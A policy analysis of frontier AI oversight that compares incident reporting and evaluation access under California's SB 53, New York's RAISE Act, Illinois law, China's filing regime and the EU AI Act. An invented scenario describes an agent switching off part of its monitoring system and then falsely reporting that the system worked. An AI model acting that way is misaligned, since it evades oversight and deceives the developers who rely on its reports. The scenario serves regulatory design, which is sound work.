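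A company that let Binghamton test an unreleased model might worry that the results would be used to build a case against it. One week after the centre's launch, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI enforcement unit. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of New York's frontier AI law and give technical help to its other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The university could promise to keep findings from the attorney general except when lives were in danger. That would probably get it more access, but it would also make the tests less useful for enforcement.

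### What California collects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A state might learn from the information on outside evaluators that CAISI tested the model, but not what CAISI found.

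Large developers also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

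The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless a tester set out to provoke the deception. If thieves copied a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law, although a warning would help most at that point. An agent's attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, would also be outside the definition unless it caused an injury or catastrophic harm or involved that kind of deception.

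From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about incidents. With so few frontier developers, it will be hard to include useful detail without revealing which company was involved. A low total will also be ambiguous, because developers with poor monitoring discover and report fewer incidents.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with California's incident reporting rule by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and meeting it. A developer that makes this declaration and then falls short violates state law, so California could end up enforcing federal guidance that is voluntary everywhere else.

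California might also learn less this way, because the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to the state. The office could avoid that by refusing to designate a standard until the federal recipient agrees to forward the reports. It has some bargaining power, since the designation is optional and developers would rather file one report than two. The clause covers only incident reports, so California would still require companies' public reports and internal-use summaries.

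### New York's shorter deadline

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her proposed replacement for the legislature's bill repeated SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators then won back some stricter terms, most importantly a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

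The event that starts the 72-hour reporting period also changed. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that the period begins when a company determines that an incident occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that a reasonable belief is enough, while California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. A developer in New York therefore can't postpone its report by prolonging the investigation. The legislature's earlier version would have required a report when a company believed that a threat was imminent.

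New York's RAISE Act divides duties by company size, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* shows that smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports. Without these requirements, a small company with a very capable model could have an accident and would not have to report it to the state. Some summaries make the law sound narrower, such as The Paypers' description of it as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

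| Information | California, SB 53 (in force) | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer's safety framework | Public | Public |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release |
| Critical safety incident | State emergency office, within 15 days of discovery | State AI office, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | 24-hour deadline |
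| Large developer's internal-use risks | State emergency office, normally every three months | State, every quarter under current guidance |

New York's AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential company reports. The department can write rules under the act and will summarize its work in annual reports, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A serious incident in its first month could easily overwhelm an office that small, though DIGIT could ask the Binghamton centre for help.

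The attorney general could also compare the centre's test results with what companies write. She can sue a large developer that makes false statements in this area or fails to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a company publishes an assessment that its model gives no real help with cyberattacks, and Binghamton's researchers then use the public version to break into a replica of a hospital network. The attorney general would have good reason to ask for the company's original results, though the break-in would not prove that the company lied, because an honest test may have missed the danger.

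### An invented incident, from developer to CAISSI

Suppose a Californian developer, with customers in New York, uses an unreleased agent to write software for its own staff. At noon on Monday 1 February 2027, engineers find signs in the logs that the agent switched off part of the monitoring system and then reported that the system was working. Nobody had been testing the agent for deception. By noon on Friday, the engineers have confirmed what happened and decided that the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

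New York's deadline would probably pass at noon on Thursday 4 February, before the engineers had finished. California's deadline would be Saturday 20 February, 15 days after they confirmed the incident. New York could therefore know about a Californian company's problem more than two weeks before the company had to tell California. DIGIT could telephone its counterparts in Sacramento if New York's confidentiality rules allow it, but it would not be required to.

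Under SB 53, the first report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. An experienced evaluator would also want the agent's instructions, the full logs and the exact version of the model. The state could ask for those, and a developer that wanted to keep good relations might send them. If the developer refused, the attorney general could open an investigation, which would take much longer.

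California may pass an incident report to the federal government after weighing the risks of sharing it, but it does not have to. New York can probably share its reports too, because much of its law came from California's. Neither the federal order on frontier models nor CAISI's published agreements set out how CAISI should receive a state's report or require it to reply.

Once the federal government has the report, a journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. SB 53's exemption from California's public-records law would not apply to a federal agency, so the agency would have to rely on the federal exemption for confidential business information. That exemption would probably protect most of the technical detail. California should still mark the sensitive passages before it sends the report, because a federal records officer may not recognize them.

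Under its voluntary agreement with the developer, CAISI could ask for access to the agent and try to reproduce the behaviour. If it found that the agent was more dangerous than the developer had reported, no law would require CAISI to tell California or New York, even if those states had prompted the investigation.

The developer could shorten this process by calling CAISSI on the first Monday, since the two already work together. No federal statute requires that call, although the FRONTIER Act would require a report to the Commerce Department. The developer might prefer to call CAISSI because the centre can't fine it. If it did call, the federal testers would know about the incident before either state did, and a state's report would mainly help them check whether the developer had given state and federal officials the same account.

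The internal-use summaries are harder to pass on to the federal government, because SB 53 does not mention them among the reports that officials may share. Officials might find authority elsewhere in state law, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to ask the developer first. The gap is odd because the summaries may describe models that CAISI is about to test. California could close it by amending SB 53 to let officials share the summaries too.

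### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester finds out what a model can do, while a compliance auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require. Suppose a company promises in its framework that biologists will test each model before release and that a committee will read their results. The auditor can check the contracts, the dates and the committee's minutes, and pass the company even if the biologists asked bad questions. A tester might find that the same model has a dangerous capability not mentioned in any of those documents.

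A state can have good evidence about a company's conduct but almost none about its models, and Illinois is close to that position. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It imposes duties similar to California's and New York's and adds annual independent audits of safety compliance. The audits don't begin until 2028, so for the first year Illinois will have to rely on what companies report. After that, how much it learns will depend on how much of each audit state officials receive. They might learn from an auditor's working papers that a test was rushed, but not from a one-page opinion that the company complied.

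New York, by contrast, has a testing centre but does not yet require audits. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed bodies, give regulators more authority over model development and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul has said she will propose further AI safety measures of her own.

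New York's legislators made a small change in 2025 that should make any later audit more useful. According to Route Fifty, a company's framework must describe its measures in detail and explain how it will "handle" risks, not how it will "approach" them, as the earlier text said. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to delay release if a model passes a specified test, but can't do much with a promise to take biological risks seriously.

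California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The organizations would have sent the state annual reports with combined findings on what models could do and how well companies reduced the risks. The state would have learned about models in general from these reports, but could not have used them to decide whether its hospitals should prepare for a particular model.

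AB 1405, also from 2025, was narrower. It would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting audits required by state law, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. California would have learned who was auditing AI systems, and perhaps which auditors to distrust, but would not have received test results. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Virginia's SB 384 provided for a study of verification organizations, a modest step that makes sense while so few auditors have experience with frontier models.

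Either kind of assessor could also test models if the law or the contract required it. A state that wants to know what models can do should specify the tests in its audit rules, including a minimum number of runs and a right to see the logs. Otherwise, the developer and its auditor will probably agree on a cheaper audit.

### How state evidence could reach federal testers

Working with CAISSI may be easier for the Binghamton centre than for DIGIT. CAISSI already has research agreements with universities that supply private tests or data, and Binghamton could ask for one. It might contribute a method for keeping agents in their closed environments, or questions about New York's infrastructure. The governor and the White House would not have to agree on AI policy for this to happen, although either might object to the agreement.

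If the centre's researchers find a weakness in a released model, they could also warn the developer, give it time to fix the problem and then publish the method without the dangerous details. CAISI's staff could read the paper, but they would learn more from the unpublished logs. Before it finds anything urgent, the centre should therefore have a federal contact and a secure way to send those logs.

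States without frontier AI laws have no comparable reports to share and no obvious way to see those filed in New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing New York's reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This suits New York because DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator. Texas or Vermont could then receive a warning without passing an AI law or waiting for the federal government. But the warning would go to a financial regulator, which would still have to pass it on to hospitals and water systems.

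California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on safety when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or directly to a federal authority. New York's attorney general has also encouraged AI employees to come forward. An employee who thinks CAISI tested a weaker version of a model than the one the company plans to sell could tell both the state and federal governments.

### Can this evidence replace a place in pre-deployment evaluations?

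State reporting laws mostly don't give a state time to prepare before a dangerous model is released. Incident reports describe something that has already happened, though it may have involved an unreleased model. Transparency reports may appear on the day of release. The internal-use summaries could come earlier, depending on when they are due. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and its summaries are due every 13 weeks. If the release is equally likely to fall at any point in that cycle, the chance that a summary is due during those six weeks is 6 in 13, or about 46%. Even then, the summary might cover only assessments the company made before it started using the new model.

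Nearly all the information a state gets before a model's release also comes from the developer. Penalties for false statements discourage lying, but they do little about badly designed tests that the company reports honestly. Whistleblowers are the main exception, but a state can't rely on them, because employees may fear for their careers or may never have seen the relevant test.

A state's own tests are independent, but for closed models they cover only the public version, while CAISI often tests a version with weakened safeguards. A state could correctly find that a model refuses to help with weapons and still underestimate what the model can do without those refusals. Binghamton's researchers can remove the safeguards from open models themselves, but only after the models are released. New York's tests also wouldn't show whether federal officials had softened a report, because the state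 would still need the federal logs to determine that.

A state laboratory can test models after their release and learn things it would not learn by taking part in federal tests. Developers change their safeguards, connect models to new tools and sometimes update models without changing their names, so a federal test from March may be a poor guide to the product a state agency is using in September. CAISSI has too few people to retest every model after every change. Binghamton could run a fixed set of private questions on the main commercial models each month and report any sudden change to CAISSI. If a model that refused to help attack a water system in May began to help in June, CAISSI would have good reason to examine it again.

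## How China and the European Union divide model evaluation between levels of government

California and New York have no settled way to exchange AI evidence with federal testers. China and the European Union (EU) both have written rules for how levels of government deal with each other on AI. A Chinese company applies to its local regulator, and the national regulator then decides. In the EU, a central AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most products that other companies build on those models.

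### China's provincial filing review

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must have it assessed and filed. Regulators interpret that condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers do this through their local internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

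In China, a new service completes its filing with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the local office registers it itself. The regulator's latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes both procedures but leaves out what the local office checks.

According to their instructions to applicants, China's local offices generally require an application form, a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials check the documents and can question the service through test accounts. If they are satisfied, they forward the application to the national regulator, which reviews it again and issues a filing number if it approves. A province can therefore delay a new service, but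 only the national regulator can approve it.

In China, the company does most of the testing. A technical document from February 2024 required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. Of the answers checked, 90% had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The listed risks are mostly banned content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of people's rights, so a service could pass and still be good at planning a cyberattack.

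By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 955 apps. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). There were 497 new filings in those ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These figures do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also do not count evaluations in the sense that CAISI's 40 did. Because they omit failed applications, outsiders cannot tell how often a province stopped something the national regulator would have accepted.

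Workloads vary widely among local offices. In January, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Headlines linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) in November mention 106 newly registered services in Beijing but only five in Shanghai. A similar American system would probably send most filings to California.

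Beijing's announcement also shows a conflict of interest. The city presents its filings as an economic achievement, but its internet office is supposed to find reasons to reject some of them. The second review by the national regulator guards against a lenient local office. It is less useful for catching dangers that neither reviewer asks about, because both start from the same file and the same standard.

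For a U.S. state, the app procedure is probably the more useful part. The national regulator decides on the underlying service, and the local office handles the many products that reuse it. Every live app must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, so a local official who finds a problem can trace it to that service. A U.S. state could ask for the same information in its purchasing contracts without federal help.

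### Models and systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write, translate or sort applications. A system is a finished product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and its seller may have licensed the model from someone else.

Under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may enforce the duties of model developers, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model through a programming interface or even its source code, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever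 is higher.

These powers cover more than the weapons and cyber risks that the U.S. federal centre concentrates on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU rules reach more models and a wider set of harms than any current U.S. state law. But under the Act, developers can release a model without an AI Office test, so the office may learn about a dangerous capability after the public has access to it.

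In the EU, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, and can propose joint investigations with the Commission. They have difficulty when they need information about a model that belongs to a company other than the system's provider.

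### A request with a deadline

Article 75(3) of the EU's AI Act lets a national authority request model information from the AI Office when it is investigating a "high-risk" AI system. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information and still be unable to finish its investigation. It may then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must supply the information without delay, within 30 days at most.

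The AI Office sends the authority only the information the office considers relevant to whether the system breaks the rules, and the authority has to keep that information confidential. The authority gets no right to test the model.

Article 75(3) handles refusals through the procedure in Chapter VI of Regulation 2019/1020, which national authorities already use to help each other with unsafe products. The body receiving a request may refuse "in duly justified cases" if the applicant has not shown that it needs the information, or if answering would substantially impair the receiving body's own work. These two grounds are close to a closed list, and any short-staffed office could be tempted to use the second. The wording implies that the AI Office has to justify a refusal, but does not expressly require it to send the applicant written reasons.

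The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change Article 75(3). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July, and the changes took effect three days later. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75* marks no amendment to paragraph 3, and the wording matches the older version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

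The Omnibus did delay the need for the procedure. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The first of these duties now take effect in December 2027. Until then an authority has little to investigate under those rules, so the 30-day deadline has probably never been tested on a real case. The deadline is a good model for drafting, but there is no evidence yet that the AI Office can meet it.

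### What the Omnibus took from national authorities and gave them

The larger change, in Article 75(1), gives the AI Office exclusive power over most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. National authorities still supervise some systems built on the developer's own model, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products.

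The new paragraph 2a lets a national authority ask the AI Office to look into a company the office supervises if the authority suspects it of breaking the rules. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it may have broken. Each country sends its requests through a single contact point, so the AI Office doesn't have to deal with every agency separately. Within four months, the AI Office must either say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must tell the contact point about major developments and the outcome, leaving out confidential information.

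This is the clearest duty to explain a refusal in either system, and clearer than anything an American state can rely on when it asks to join a federal evaluation. But four months is far too long for a test before release, and the Act sets no penalty for a late reply. A member state could sue the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, but that would take even longer.

Under Article 88, a national authority may make a third kind of request, asking the Commission to use its powers over a model developer where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its own work. The article sets no deadline for an answer and does not require reasons.

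National authorities may also take part in the AI Office's investigations of systems. The new *Article 75a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. The Office may appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. It must share what it learns from this monitoring with the relevant authorities, whereas the staff loans discussed earlier would leave an American state with a better-trained employee but almost no information it could use.

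National authorities can also get expert help from the EU. A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, and Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* requires the AI Office to give national authorities a practical way to ask the panel for help.

### Germany and its Länder

EU member states are countries, so their dealings with the AI Office are a poor comparison for those between Texas and the US federal government. Germany is a closer comparison because it is a federation that had to divide its share of the work with its 16 states, the Länder.

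Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, responsible by default. The Länder supervise AI that their own public bodies use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. Federal and Land authorities that already check products such as machines or toys also check the AI in them. A new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur must provide expertise on request to authorities facing complex decisions, and may set up a joint federal and Land committee.

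Part of this division has a constitutional origin. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, reported concerns among legal scholars that an earlier draft might conflict with Germany's constitution, because a federal agency would have supervised how Land authorities used AI. The final law avoids most of that problem by leaving supervision of Land public bodies to authorities chosen under Land law.

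It also gives a subnational government a way to get information about a frontier model. Suppose a Land's schools start using a new system in January 2028 to decide which pupils get places, and a local company built the system on an American developer's model. The Land's supervisory authority suspects that the system ranks children with foreign names lower, but neither company will hand over the results of the model's bias tests. On 1 March the authority could send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which would have until 31 March to supply whatever information the Office considered relevant. Article 75(3) does not seem to require the request to go through the Bundesnetzagentur, whereas a request under paragraph 2a would have to.

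The Länder did not want all the work the government's bill would give them. In March, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Land governments, asked for more federal enforcement to make it uniform and limit the Länder's costs (*Drucksache 97/26 (Beschluss)*, 2026). The Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde* (2026) puts the estimated annual cost of the bill at about €33.1 million for the Länder and €15.9 million for the federal administration.

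The Bundesrat consented to the law on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). *KI-MIG*, a statement published that month by the TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, reported that the federal government and the Länder had agreed in principle to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur. They still had to conclude the administrative agreement. If they do, the Länder may end up doing less than the law's wording suggests. American states that campaign for a part in federal testing might also decide, once they see what it would cost, that they would rather just receive the results.

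### Access, decisions, requests and refusals

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access to the model | Local and national regulators, through the service | The AI Office; national authorities get model information through it |
| Who decides | The national regulator on new services, the local office on apps that use a filed model | The AI Office on models and most systems by the same developer, national authorities on most other systems |
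| What the lower level may ask for | Explanations from the provider; no published right to information from the national regulator | Model information, an assessment of a suspected breach, or use of the Commission's powers over a developer |
| Whether a refusal must be explained | To the company in some cases, but apparently not to the province | Expressly for an assessment, by implication for information, and not under Article 88 |

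In China, a 2022 rule on filing algorithms, a related procedure, gives regulators 30 working days to tell an applicant why they rejected an incomplete file. The rule may not cover the review of a whole AI service. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at the problem, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months.

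That duty would in any case protect companies. China is a unitary state, and a provincial internet office belongs to a hierarchy led from Beijing, so it has no independent standing to demand an explanation. The Chinese arrangement is evidence that a central regulator can use local offices to handle many applications. A state that distrusts federal testing wants to know whether a local government could act as a check on a central one, and the Chinese arrangement provides no evidence about that.

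The European comparison has the opposite weakness, because member states are stronger than American states. They approved the AI Act through their ministers and can take the Commission to court in their own right. They also hold most of Europe's intelligence, since national security remains their responsibility and the Act excludes systems used only for that purpose. In the United States, the federal government has both access to the models and the classified intelligence. Article 75 shows that two levels of government can agree on a procedure for requesting commercially sensitive model information, but it is not a precedent for sharing a classified test with a state.

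### What depends on compulsory access

American developers let the federal centre test their models by agreement, so several features of the Chinese and EU systems would not work in the United States. China can review a service before its release because the provider needs a filing number. Its interim rules also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. The AI Office can promise a national authority information that a developer has withheld because it can demand that information and fine a company that refuses. Article 75a's inspections and access orders depend on the same kind of power. If the federal centre made similar promises to a state, a developer could stop it from keeping them by declining to cooperate.

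Other features need only a decision by Congress or the Commerce Department. One contact point per state, a fixed list of what a request must contain, a deadline for the reply and written reasons for a refusal all bind the government without requiring companies to hand over anything new. Sharing test results depends partly on the developer. A rule like Article 75(3) could require the federal centre to answer a state's request within 30 days, and the centre could send results it already had if the developer's terms allowed. If the developer had never provided them, the centre could meet the deadline only by saying so.
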